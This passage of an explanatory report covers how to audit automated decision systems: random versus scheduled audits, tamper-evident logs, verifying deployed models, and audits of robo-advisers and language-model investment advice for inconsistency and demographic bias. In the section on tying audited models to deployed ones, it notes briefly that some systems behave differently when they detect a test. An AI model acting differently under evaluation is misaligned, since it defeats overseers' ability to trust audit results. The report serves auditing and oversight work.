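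The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees state and local air monitors, published on its website the schedule for monitors that run one day in three. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on average when these monitors were off. Among the sites with worse air on their days off, 18 percent would have failed the federal standard instead of meeting it if the figures had included the difference. The analysis did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA has since acted to restrict access to the schedule and has agreed to screen sites regularly using other pollution measurements.

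The published schedule can't be the whole explanation, because pollution was also about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off, and those have no scheduled days off. The EPA Office of Inspector General warns that the state and local agencies that run the monitors could switch them off on days when they expect high pollution. An auditor of algorithms should therefore be wary of letting the firm decide when data collection pauses, even if the audit dates are secret. A firm could also find it easier than a city to behave well for a single day, since changing a software setting usually takes much less work than cutting a city's emissions.

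### A simple deterrence condition

Suppose a deviation earns someone g dollars a day, and they lose F dollars if an audit catches it. Audits come at random, at an average rate of μ per day, and each one catches any deviation under way that day. Another day of deviation then brings in g dollars and adds an expected penalty of μF, so it does not pay if

μF > g

If the deviation earns $10,000 a day and the penalty is $2 million, the audit rate μ must exceed 10,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.005 per day, so audits must come more often than once every 200 days on average. If the auditor instead came exactly every 200 days and checked only what the system was doing that day, someone could deviate for 199 days, stop for one, and keep $1.99 million.

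If an audit catches a deviation with probability q, the condition becomes μqF > g. For example, if audits miss half of all deviations, they have to run every 100 days. F should include only what the decision-maker expects to lose. A $2 million fine on a firm may not deter an employee whose bonus depends on the deviation.

Audits also have to stay unpredictable after one has just taken place. If a regulator promises one surprise audit every six months and it comes in January, the firm knows it is safe until July. The regulator would do better to draw lots every morning, with a 1 in 200 chance of an audit regardless of when the last one took place. Even the day after an audit, the firm would then face a 14 percent chance of another within 30 days.

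Random audits deter deliberate deviation, but they find accidental faults more slowly because they sometimes leave long gaps. With these odds, there is a 16 percent chance of no audit for a whole year. An accidental fault would last 200 days on average before the next audit, compared with 100 days if audits came at fixed 200-day intervals, because faults are more likely to start during the longer gaps.

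### Random checks and periodic reviews

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out the best timing for inspections of a firm that cares about its reputation and pays no fines. The firm's product quality is either high or low. It is redrawn at random times, and the firm's effort raises the odds that it comes out high. The firm chooses its effort in secret and earns more when the public thinks its quality is higher. A regulator commits in advance to a rule for timing inspections, which may include random dates. Each inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the current quality to everyone. The regulator wants the best rule that gives the firm a reason to always make full effort.

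If the firm would make the effort anyway, the regulator inspects only for information, for example to help parents choose between schools. Just after an inspection the regulator knows the quality, so inspecting again would reveal almost nothing. A new inspection becomes more useful as the regulator grows less certain. The best time to inspect is when the information becomes worth the cost, which happens at a predictable time after the last inspection, and a random inspection could easily come too early or too late.

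If the regulator cares only about effort, random inspections at a constant rate are best. Effort today helps the firm only if an inspection comes before quality is randomly redrawn. With fixed dates, the firm has the least incentive to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to set the dates close enough together to motivate effort even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle. Random inspections at a constant rate keep the incentive the same at all times, so it never has to be stronger than necessary.

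The exact condition is that the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T) must always be at least k(r + λ)/λ. Here T is the time to the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality is randomly redrawn, and k is the cost of effort. One of the paper's illustrations uses r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.2 × 1.1 ÷ 1 = 0.22. If time is in years, fixed inspections can then be at most 1.38 years apart, but random ones can average 3.2 years apart, so the regulator needs fewer than half as many inspections.

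When both information and effort matter, the best policy may combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate. A longer holiday weakens the firm's incentive at the start, so the regulator must compensate by inspecting more firms when the holiday ends. The table shows this policy with the same numbers.

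| Length of holiday | Firms inspected as it ends | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.1 years |
| 1 year | 57% | 2.4 years |
| 1.38 years | 100% | 1.4 years |

The first row is purely random inspection and the last is a periodic review. A regulator that wants some predictability can have a six-month holiday with only about 5 percent more inspections than with no holiday. The best holiday length depends on what the information is worth and what inspections cost. If inspections are cheap enough, the regulator will inspect so often for information that the firm makes full effort anyway, and fixed dates are best. If inspections or effort are expensive, the regulator should rely more on random dates.

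Much of this applies to algorithms that need maintenance. Whether a credit score stays accurate depends partly on how carefully staff maintain it and partly on chance events such as a recession, and lenders care about their reputations. The basic model is less suited to deliberate changes to a setting, which take effect at once and are just as easy to reverse. But Varas and colleagues also show that the best policy approaches purely random inspection as quality becomes very short-lived and inspections become correspondingly cheap. This is because a firm that knew the date could improve just before the inspection and relapse afterwards.

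Other assumptions are less realistic for algorithms. An inspection in the model always reveals the true quality, as a good reconciliation might, but a test of an approval gap on a few hundred cases often would not. The main model also leaves out fines, which regulators can impose on lenders and investment advisers. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to favour scheduled reviews, since fines already provide some of the incentive. Also missing from the main model is news from elsewhere, such as the inquiries that exposed both of Betterment's coding errors. The most important difference for algorithms is that an inspection in the model reveals only the firm's current quality, whereas an auditor with good logs can see what happened months ago.

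### When scheduled inspections work better

A regulator may skip audits it had planned. In *Relational enforcement*, the published version of Wagner and Knoepfle's paper, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) study an inspector who pays for every inspection and expects to find nothing wrong, and so is tempted to skip some. If the dates are random, the firm can't distinguish a skipped inspection from a chance gap between inspections. If the date is fixed, the firm notices a skipped inspection immediately, concludes that nobody is watching, and stops complying. The inspector would lose more from this than it would save by skipping, so it carries out the inspection.

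Their best arrangement for such an inspector combines fixed dates with self-reporting. The firm knows whether it is complying and reports this to the inspector. As long as it reports compliance, it pays no fines and gets regular inspections, but it faces the maximum penalty if an inspection shows that it lied. If it admits a breach, it pays a lump sum and then a continuing fine until it complies again. The inspector doesn't visit during that time because there is nothing to discover. The lump sum is lower for early disclosure, because otherwise the firm might keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection.

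Even in this model, an inspector who can commit to random dates does better by using them. Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make the commitment credible. One is to have one body schedule inspections and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, for example, the European Central Bank or the national regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so the body that chooses the dates isn't tempted to save money by skipping some. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the results, so that anyone can count the inspections. A regulator could also draw the year's audit dates in January, leave them sealed with a third party, and publish them in December.

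The right timing also depends on the kind of work. Achim and Knoepfle cite a result that, when inspectors can commit to a policy in advance, random inspections give the best incentives for preventing a breakdown, and scheduled ones for achieving a breakthrough. If someone neglects a system that might fail, the job may well end before a distant inspection, so only the risk of an early one worries them. A neglected research project takes longer, so the person neglecting it can expect to still be there for the next scheduled review.

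Running a deployed decision system mostly means preventing breakdowns, which favours unannounced audits. Rebuilding a faulty system is closer to working towards a breakthrough, so a regulator that has ordered a firm to rebuild one might prefer audits at fixed milestones.

### How retained logs change the problem

Surprise matters most when an audit reveals only what the system is doing that day. If the firm instead keeps a complete log and each audit covers every day since the last one, behaving well just before an audit does not hide an earlier deviation. The table shows what happens to a ten-day deviation, assuming that audits come at random and that the auditor recognises the deviation whenever the evidence includes it.

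| Average time between audits | Chance of detection, audit of one day | Chance of detection, full lookback | Average detection delay with full lookback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 100% | 30 days |
| 90 days | 11% | 100% | 90 days |
| 200 days | 5% | 100% | 200 days |
| 365 days | 3% | 100% | 365 days |

More frequent audits make detection more likely when there is no lookback, but with a full lookback they only make it quicker. Fixed dates would halve the delays in the last column, so an auditor with reliable logs has a good reason to prefer scheduled audits.

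In the earlier example, fixed dates also deter deviation as effectively as random ones. Someone who starts deviating the day after an audit and continues for 200 days gains 200 × $10,000, or $2 million, equal to the penalty. Any fixed interval shorter than 200 days makes deviation unprofitable, and random audits need an average interval below the same limit. If the person must also repay everything they gained, deviation is unprofitable at any interval, as long as detection is certain and they still have the money.

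The money may no longer be there, since employees leave and firms fail. Repayment may also come too late to help customers. If a lender wrongly refuses someone a mortgage, that person may lose the house before an auditor finds the error. Frequent audits still help limit this kind of harm, even if they add little deterrence.

With a lookback, a person who has deviated for a single day already faces the full flat penalty of $2 million, so they have no financial reason to stop before the next audit. A penalty that grows with the length of the deviation would give them a reason to stop, as would a lower penalty for early disclosure.

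All of this depends on the log being complete and accurate. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If anyone edits an old entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match. The firm sends the latest hash to the auditor every day, so it can't rewrite the log and recalculate the hashes without the auditor noticing.

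The hashes show whether anyone changed an entry after writing it, but not whether the entry was true or whether the software left out a case. The auditor still has to reconcile the log with an independent record, such as customers' own copies of their decisions. The firm must also keep the log for longer than the longest gap between audits. If audits come at random every 200 days on average, about one gap in forty will last more than two years.

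Surprise is still useful within a scheduled audit. The auditor can announce the date but keep secret which decisions they will replay and which customers they will contact. They can also submit a few ordinary applications during the year, without telling the firm when, and later check that the log records each one with the correct result.

### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

An audit does little for customers if the firm runs a different model from the one audited. Some systems also behave differently when they detect a test. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the model they examined made the firm's ordinary decisions.

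The simplest method uses version records. The auditor calculates a hash of the audited model, its settings and the code that prepares its inputs, and the firm records the hash of the running version with every decision. Changing even one number in the model changes the hash, so an update that someone forgot to report is easy to spot. However, the auditor still relies on the firm to record the hash of the version that actually ran.

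The auditor can test that statement by replaying a random sample of logged decisions through the audited version. If another model made 1 percent of the decisions and always disagreed with the audited version, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of its decisions. If the two models disagreed on only a tenth of those cases, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of finding a disagreement. Replay is therefore good at finding a model that behaves very differently but poor at finding one that differs only for a few people.

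If the firm wants to keep its model secret, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that it calculates from the model and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the firm can't later claim that it came from a different one. Like the zero-knowledge proofs of Uddin and colleagues, a commitment alone doesn't show that the firm uses the model on its customers.

To close this gap, the auditor could choose real decisions at random and ask the bank to prove that the committed model produces the same output from the same inputs. The auditor should get at least some of those inputs and outputs from customers, because the bank could otherwise supply records that fit the model. If the bank also printed the commitment on every decision letter, customers could compare letters to see whether the bank claimed to use the same model for every decision.

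### Which updates preserve an audit's findings?

If hashes must match exactly, any update, even one that corrects an error, takes the model outside the audit. That is impractical for a firm that retrains its model every week, particularly since a comprehensive audit can take several months, as Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. They ask which updates would leave the audited property unchanged, so that the finding still holds. They focus on statistical parity, the absolute value of the approval gap.

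An earlier method accepted an update if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this set must contain almost enough information to reconstruct the old model, so a firm that complies can hardly change anything. Their method aims to let the firm choose among the many quite different models that could have the same gap between groups.

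The firm gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, and describes the class of models it might switch to. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the firm uses now. In a "weak" audit, the auditor estimates the current gap and finds one model in the new class whose gap is as close to it as the class allows, within a chosen margin of error. In a "strong" audit, the auditor tries to find every model in the class that preserves the gap, and no others. The firm could then switch to any of these models without a new audit of the gap.

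Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible if the class contains a finite number of models, but that neither is possible for some infinitely flexible classes. Checking every model on a finite list also takes fairly little extra data. Suppose a lender approves about half of its applicants. Estimating the gap for one model to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 4,800 cases per group. Doing the same for 50 models at once, with a Bonferroni correction, takes about 13,500 cases per group, less than three times as many. The auditor can run the same past applications through all 50. A firm could therefore submit its planned versions together and get approval for those that pass.

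An update that preserves the gap can still change a lender's decisions substantially. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of men and 56 percent of women, and an update reverses these figures. The gap is still 4 points, so the update passes, even though the lender now favours women. An update that cuts the rates to 30 and 26 percent also passes, though it refuses many more people. The auditor would need separate limits on the direction of the gap, the approval rates and the accuracy of the model.

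The method also relies on the firm to supply a random sample, which is a weakness if the firm may be deviating on purpose. The auditor would do better to draw the cases from a tamper-evident log after reconciling it with other records. Finally, the gap depends on who applies as well as on the model. In Cook County, fairness changed while the assessed values stayed the same, and the gap for an approved credit model could likewise change if its applicants did. A regulator that approves updates in advance should therefore make its approvals expire or require the firm to keep measuring the gap among recent applicants.

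## What have audits of automated investment advice found?

Investment advice has no measure as obvious as the approval gap, which an auditor can check when a lender adopts a new model, because a recommendation is not simply favourable or unfavourable. An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, asks clients questions online, recommends a portfolio and often trades it for them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, put the assets that such firms manage at more than $2 trillion. Betterment's faults were in the trading, but most published audits test the earlier steps, from the questions to the recommendation. Outsiders can often run these tests by filling in the questionnaire themselves.

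### From answers to a portfolio

Yan and colleagues describe how one leading Chinese adviser, which they do not name, uses clients' answers to decide which investments to permit. A new client answers 11 questions on topics such as income, investing experience and attitude to losses. Each answer carries a fixed number of points, and the total, between 18 and 89, puts the client in one of five risk categories. The most cautious category, C1, covers scores of 18 and 19, while C4 runs from 39 to 68 and C5 from 69 to 89. A client who prefers a 4 percent return with no risk of loss goes into C1 regardless of their other answers.

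The firm also rates its products from R1 to R5. A client in C4 who tries to buy an R5 product must first retake the questionnaire and reach C5. Clients can choose among three ready-made strategies, including "Aggressive", which aims to hold 47 percent in equities, and "Stable", which aims to hold 24 percent. They have to approve each trade. At a typical US adviser, trades follow automatically once the client has finished the questionnaire and funded the account, so the answers matter even more there.

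### Suitability as a reference standard

Regulators require investment advice to be suitable. In practice, this means the advice must follow from what clients say about their goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk, according to *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) list risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash, and argue that advice based on only one of these is unsuitable.

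Suitability is hard to audit because the standard does not specify a particular portfolio. Two competent advisers might recommend 50 and 65 percent in stocks to the same person, and neither would necessarily be wrong, so an auditor can rarely call a single recommendation a deviation unless it is extreme. Testing how recommendations vary between clients is easier. An auditor has reason to question the advice if it stays the same when a client needs the money in 2 years instead of 25, or if it changes when only the client's ethnicity does.

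### Trying every combination of answers

A questionnaire with ten questions and four options for each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers. A script can submit a large share of them, and sometimes all. Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz did this in 2016 with seven German, three British and three US automated advisers. They sorted the questions into 35 types and looked at how the answers affected the risk profile and the recommended portfolio. Ross (2019) summarises their results in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*.

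Some questions had no effect on the risk assessment. They may have been asked for legitimate reasons such as record-keeping, but a client who reports large debts would reasonably assume that the answer counts. Most of the questionnaires also scored too low on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the answers to related questions agree. This is partly because alpha tends to rise with the number of questions, and the automated advisers generally asked fewer than human advisers do.

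In *What drives robo advice*, Scherer and Lehner collected the recommendations that one of the largest US advisers gave for 151,200 combinations of answers. They found that the type of goal and the investment horizon dominated the advice.

These audits are old, but their method suits frequent auditing well. An auditor can save the complete table of answers and portfolios, rerun the script after every software release, and list the rows that changed. For a points system like the Chinese adviser's, this would reveal any change to the points or cut-offs, even one that affected only a rare combination of answers. The comparison would have no sampling error and almost no false alarms, though the auditor would have to exclude changes the firm had announced.

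### The same investor at different firms

Other audits compared firms. In a comparison published in 2020, researchers entered the details of three invented investors on 53 US and German platforms. On average, the platforms recommended 35 percent equities for the cautious investor, 56 percent for the moderate one and 73 percent for the aggressive one. But the recommendations for the cautious investor ranged from 0 to 100 percent equities.

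The research firm Morningstar ran a similar test in 2023 with two investors, both with moderate risk tolerance. One was 30 and saving for a house deposit in seven years, and the other was 40 and saving for retirement in 25 years. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Robo Portfolios Vary Widely for Same Client Profile* (2023), four of the seven advisers tested recommended exactly the same portfolio to both. Amy Arnott, the portfolio manager who reported the results, suspected that these advisers gave more weight to risk tolerance than to the investment horizon.

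Of the four, Merrill Edge put 91 percent of the money in equities and E-Trade put in 44 percent. If share prices fell by 40 percent and everything else held its value, the house buyer would lose about 36 percent of the money at Merrill Edge and 18 percent at E-Trade. The Merrill Edge portfolio looks risky for someone who needs the money in seven years, and the E-Trade portfolio looks cautious for someone with 25 years to wait.

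The differences between firms are weak evidence of a problem by themselves, because no rule requires advisers to agree. Identical advice from one firm to two very different clients is better evidence, though two invented clients are a very small sample. Morningstar could test only seven of the 20 advisers it intended to include, because the others required people to register or open an account before answering the questions. The results are also out of date. One of the seven, J.P. Morgan, closed its service in late 2023 (Morningstar, 2025).

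### Reversing the order of the options

Unlike a script that fills in a questionnaire, people can be affected by the order of the options. In 2020, Yan and colleagues asked 3,146 experienced US investors how large a fall in a $100,000 portfolio they could tolerate over a year. The largest option was a 40 percent loss, which 28 percent of the investors chose when it was at the bottom of the list and 39 percent chose when it was at the top. Order made little or no difference to answers to factual questions, such as age and education.

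They then ran a randomised trial with the Chinese adviser, starting in October 2024. Clients with even account numbers saw the options for each question listed from lowest score to highest, and clients with odd numbers saw them in reverse. The questions, options and points were the same for both groups. By April 2025, 7,141 clients had taken part.

| | Lowest score first | Highest score first |
|---|---|---|
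| Clients | 3,542 | 3,599 |
| In the most cautious category, C1 | 161 | 78 |
| In the top risk category, C5 | 1,697 (48%) | 2,035 (57%) |

Reversing the order raised the risk score by an average of 3.35 points on a scale from 18 to 89. This small shift moved many clients into the top category because the average score was 67, just below the cut-off of 69. To check that clients with odd and even account numbers did not differ for some other reason, Yan and colleagues compared the scores of 3,142 clients who joined after the trial, when the order no longer depended on the account number, and found no difference.

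The order of the options also affected how clients invested. Among the 1,746 clients who bought robo-advised products, those who had seen the highest-scoring option first put about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy, or 12 percent of the average purchase. But clients who saw that option first were 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy robo-advised products at all. Yan and colleagues suggest that some stayed out because inflated scores pointed them towards a strategy they found too risky. Since the order affected who invested, the investors in the two groups may have differed in other ways too, which makes the result for the Aggressive strategy much less secure than the effect on risk scores.

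An audit of the allocation code would miss this, because the difference arose on the screen where clients chose their answers, before the code received any input. The code added up the points correctly and applied the right cut-offs to both groups. A replay test would reproduce every client's category from the recorded answers, and a script that submitted every combination of answers would get the same table from both versions.

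To find it, an auditor needs real clients or a record of what the screen looked like. The version history should therefore cover the questionnaire's layout and wording as well as the code. An ordinary firm could also run a randomised test like this one. An auditor needs about 520 clients per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 48 and 57 percent. The Chinese adviser's trial took in 1,323 new clients in about nine weeks. If the order affected new clients as much as it affected everyone else, the adviser could have run the test on them alone in about seven weeks.

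Yan and colleagues worry that a firm could exploit the effect. A firm that earned more from risky products could list the boldest options first, then cite its clients' own answers to justify the advice. The deviation would be deliberate, but every calculation would remain intact. Randomising the order for each client would remove most of the bias from the average score but not from any one person's. The researchers propose asking each client two risk-tolerance questions, one with the boldest option at the top and one with it at the bottom, and averaging the results.

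The trial shows that the two orders lead to different advice, but it cannot show which group of clients got the right advice, because there is no neutral version to treat as correct.

### Advice that follows one answer

People now also ask large language models about investing. These models have no fixed table of points, and clients can describe their circumstances in any words, so an auditor cannot try every input. Ross and Lo instead wrote 1,000 synthetic client profiles in which characteristics such as age, income and savings varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, built a portfolio for each client from a list of 20 products. Ross and Lo then trained simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the profiles, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

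In most of the four models, stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon carried less, and income carried very little. The weight was spread more evenly in GPT-5.4, the most capable model.

The summary measure of concentration is the sum of the squared weights. Five equally weighted characteristics would give a score of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one of the five had 80 percent of the weight and the others had 5 percent each, the score would be 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. GPT-4o's equity recommendations scored 0.78. Making the models search the web before answering had mixed effects. For GPT-4o, it cut concentration by 65 percent for cash and savings but raised it by 16 percent for equities.

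Ross and Lo argue that the audit does not require a correct portfolio for each client, because no sound method of getting from a profile to a portfolio should depend almost entirely on one input. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much weight is too much, and the measured weights depend partly on the invented profiles. If all the clients had been between 40 and 45, age would have seemed unimportant even if the adviser relied on it heavily.

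### Asking the same person twice

Heavy reliance on one answer does more harm because people don't always give the same answer. Bakshi and colleagues used a US survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009 and asked both times how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four options from "substantial" risk to none. Of the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41 percent gave a different answer the second time.

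The researchers drew 800 households from the survey and described each one twice to seven language models in October 2026. Age, education, income and wealth stayed the same, and only the answer to the risk question changed, from the person's 2007 answer to their 2009 one. The table gives the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points. The last column comes from repeating exactly the same prompt, which the researchers did for 200 of the households.

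| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

An auditor who only repeated the same prompt would have concluded that the advice was stable. The advice varied because clients' answers varied. Averaged over the seven models, the change was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice to them also depended more strongly on the answer.

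Some people may really have become more or less cautious, particularly since a financial crisis came between the two interviews. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with 171 people from a Swiss and German study, who had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice changed by an average of between 11 and 18 points, much as before. Rewording the prompt also made little difference.

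### How much should the advice move?

Advice ought to respond to a client's attitude to risk, so the ideal change is not zero. Bakshi and colleagues set a benchmark using classical test theory, which treats each answer as a true attitude plus random noise. The answer's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. The correlation between the two interviews, 0.47, serves as an estimate of it. The other facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, also predict the answer to some extent, and account for a share R² of its variation, here 0.21. The weight that the answer deserves on top of those facts is

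λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Suppose the four options are levels 1 to 4, the facts suggest a client is at level 2, and the client chooses level 3. The best estimate of the client's attitude is 2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2), or 2.33. A one-level change in the answer should therefore change the estimate by only a third of a level, and the advice by only a third as much as it would if the answer were certain to be right.

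The researchers added a note that answers to this question are very reliable, to see how the models would treat an answer that was certain to be right. The note made almost no difference for five of the seven models, which suggests that they were already taking the answer at face value. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have under the benchmark.

This multiple is less certain than the swings. If some of the change in people's answers was genuine, the answers are more reliable than 0.47 implies. With a reliability of 0.57, the figure from the six-month study, the multiple falls to between 1.8 and 2.4. With a reliability of 0.8, which is very generous, it falls to between 1.3 and 1.5 for six models and to 1.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is statistically compatible with no excess. The benchmark also assumes that the note reveals how a model would respond to a known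 attitude, which nobody can verify from outside. It tests only whether a model is consistent with its own view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, and that view could be wrong.

### One clarifying question

A note warning the model that the answer is unreliable reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the seven models, but it also moved recommendations for all clients towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4 percent in stocks to 22 percent. This is arguably worse than the original problem for clients who meant what they said.

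Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the models received a previous answer and a new one that differed by one level. In one version, the client then said they had picked the wrong statement by mistake, and in another, the client confirmed that the change was deliberate. The ideal adviser would ignore the mistake and respond fully to the deliberate change.

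| Approach | Unwanted change after a mistake | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 1.00 |
| Advise at once, with a warning about noise | 17.8 points | 0.52 |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 1.12 |

The warning cut both figures by only about half, because it didn't give the model the information needed to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. The question provided that information. This is a best case, since the researchers supplied the question and scripted clear replies, and a real client may answer vaguely, with something like "I suppose so".

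The retest is cheap enough to run often. The main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98 in fees, so a firm could afford to repeat them whenever its supplier changed the model. Bakshi and colleagues recommend using a firm's own returning clients where possible, partly because an adviser could be tuned to pass a test on a fixed public dataset.

### Changing who the client is

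Two other audits from 2026 varied the client's demographic characteristics, as in a paired test. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), researchers at Bond University gave 1,000 invented client profiles to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. For each profile, the models chose a portfolio with 30, 60 or 90 percent in equities. Each model saw every profile five times, which produced 15,000 recommendations.

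Risk tolerance and investment horizon had by far the largest effects on the recommendations. Each model gave the same answer all five times for 83 to 92 percent of profiles, but all three models agreed on only 73 percent. Claude recommended somewhat riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men. The odds ratio was 1.44, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a riskier portfolio to 59 percent. The researchers found no such effect for the other two models.

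Gemini recommended slightly more cautious portfolios to clients who were not white. For one typical client, a 45-year-old man with a high income, the estimated chance of getting the riskiest portfolio was about 37 percent if he was white and between 27 and 29 percent if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers deliberately chose a client near the boundary between two portfolios, where such effects look largest. The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 5,000 recommendations per model, because each profile got five nearly identical answers, which together contain little more information than one. When the researchers ran Gemini once per profile with its randomness set to zero, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

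The findings of no effect are also limited by what the audit could detect. For GPT 5.5, it could reliably detect a gender effect only if the effect was large enough to change a 50 percent chance to about 60 percent, and an ethnicity effect only if it changed that chance to about 64 percent. The audit could easily have missed smaller effects, which might still matter over a working life.

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, found much larger differences in 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, an older model. Each request for advice was the same except for the invented Indian client's gender, caste, education, district and other characteristics. The model also estimated each client's income, savings and wealth before and after following the advice. Mahajan reports that its estimates of total resources were 60 percent higher for men than for women before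 the advice and 47 percent higher after it. The estimates were also lower for clients from disadvantaged castes than for those in the general category. The model more often suggested cautious saving and basic financial literacy to women, and investing and starting a business to men.

The size of the gender gap is uncertain, though its direction is clear. Mahajan reports gaps of 60 and 47 percent, but the averages in Mahajan's table give about 48 and 38 percent. Mahajan also reports that naming the client's district shrank the gap after advice to 8 percent, but the table's averages still give about 47 percent.

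A gap in estimated wealth is also different from a gap in advice. Mahajan's profiles left out income and wealth, so GPT-4o had to fill them in, and it may have reproduced real inequalities between men and women in India. The Bond University profiles stated income, goals and risk tolerance, which left less room for assumptions. The two audits used different models and countries, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that advisers should ask for financial facts before recommending anything and that auditors should test what happens when a client leaves them out.

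### Why good results are hard to recognise

Checking whether clients ended up with more money would be simpler but would take far too long. Suppose bad advice costs clients an average of 1 percentage point of return a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points from year to year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, an auditor would need 7.85 × 5² ÷ 1², or about 196 years of returns. Studying more clients barely helps, because the same markets drive all their returns. An adviser who put everyone in stocks would also look skilled after a decade of high returns, even if many of the clients could not have afforded a decade of poor returns.

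Testing recommendations avoids the wait but doesn't check the list of products they are chosen from. Morningstar's *Are Robo-Advisors Still Worth It?* explains that advisers can earn money by moving clients' uninvested cash into in-house accounts and keeping part of the interest, or by using their own funds. Suppose every portfolio on a firm's list holds 12 percent in a cash account that pays 2 percentage points less than clients could get elsewhere. This costs clients 0.24 percent of their savings a year, about as much as the 0.25 percent fee that one US adviser, SoFi, charges openly. The firm could still pass every test of consistency and fairness because it treats all its clients the same way. To find the cost, an auditor has to compare the firm's products with outside alternatives and trace what the firm earns from each product.

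Using invented clients is another weakness. It lets an auditor change one fact at a time, but invented clients state their goals, income and attitude to risk clearly and never contradict themselves. An audit without real people would have missed the effect of answer order. Even Bakshi and colleagues, who used real households' answers, put them into tidy prompts that few people would write.

### What supervisors ask advisers to test

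US guidance on robo-advisers dates from 2016, when FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, described regular testing of an algorithm's output as good practice. In 2017, SEC staff suggested that advisers test their code before using it and periodically afterwards, and check that it performs as they have told clients. Neither document creates a legal duty by itself, but broader law does, such as Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted for brokers in 2019. In the EU, suitability is a legal requirement, and the European Securities and Markets Authority explained in its 2022 guidelines how firms should meet it. Firms have to collect reliable information from clients and check it for consistency. Under the guidelines, they should also monitor and test their algorithms.

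Bakshi and colleagues still treated these texts as the relevant ones in October 2026. They point out that regulators wrote them for questionnaires that feed a transparent calculation, which is very different from how a language model works. They suggest that firms assessing suitability should also measure and report how much the advice would change if the same client answered a second time, though they do not claim that current rules require this.

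Firms that follow the guidance would catch some faults more easily than others. Betterment needed to test whether its code performed as advertised. But a firm could test its code thoroughly and never learn that its clients' risk scores depend on which answer option is listed first. Words such as "periodically" also let firms choose how often to audit. An adviser that wanted to go further would already have much of the data it needed. The Chinese firm, for instance, asks its clients to retake the questionnaire every two years or so, which gives it thousands of pairs of answers to compare.

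## How are credit, insurance and other scoring systems audited?

A credit score is easier to check than investment advice because it is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. However, the lender may wait years to find out whether the prediction was right, and it never finds out for the applicants it refused.

### Three checks on a credit score

The Federal Reserve's guidance on models, SR 26-2, replaced the US bank regulators' 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2026. SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts.

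The first is conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. Suppose a bank builds a score from loans it made in 2020, when government relief payments helped many Americans keep up with their debts. A validator should ask whether the score will underestimate risk now that the payments have stopped. If a model is too complex to assess from theory, the guidance suggests measuring how its inputs affect its outputs or comparing it with other models.

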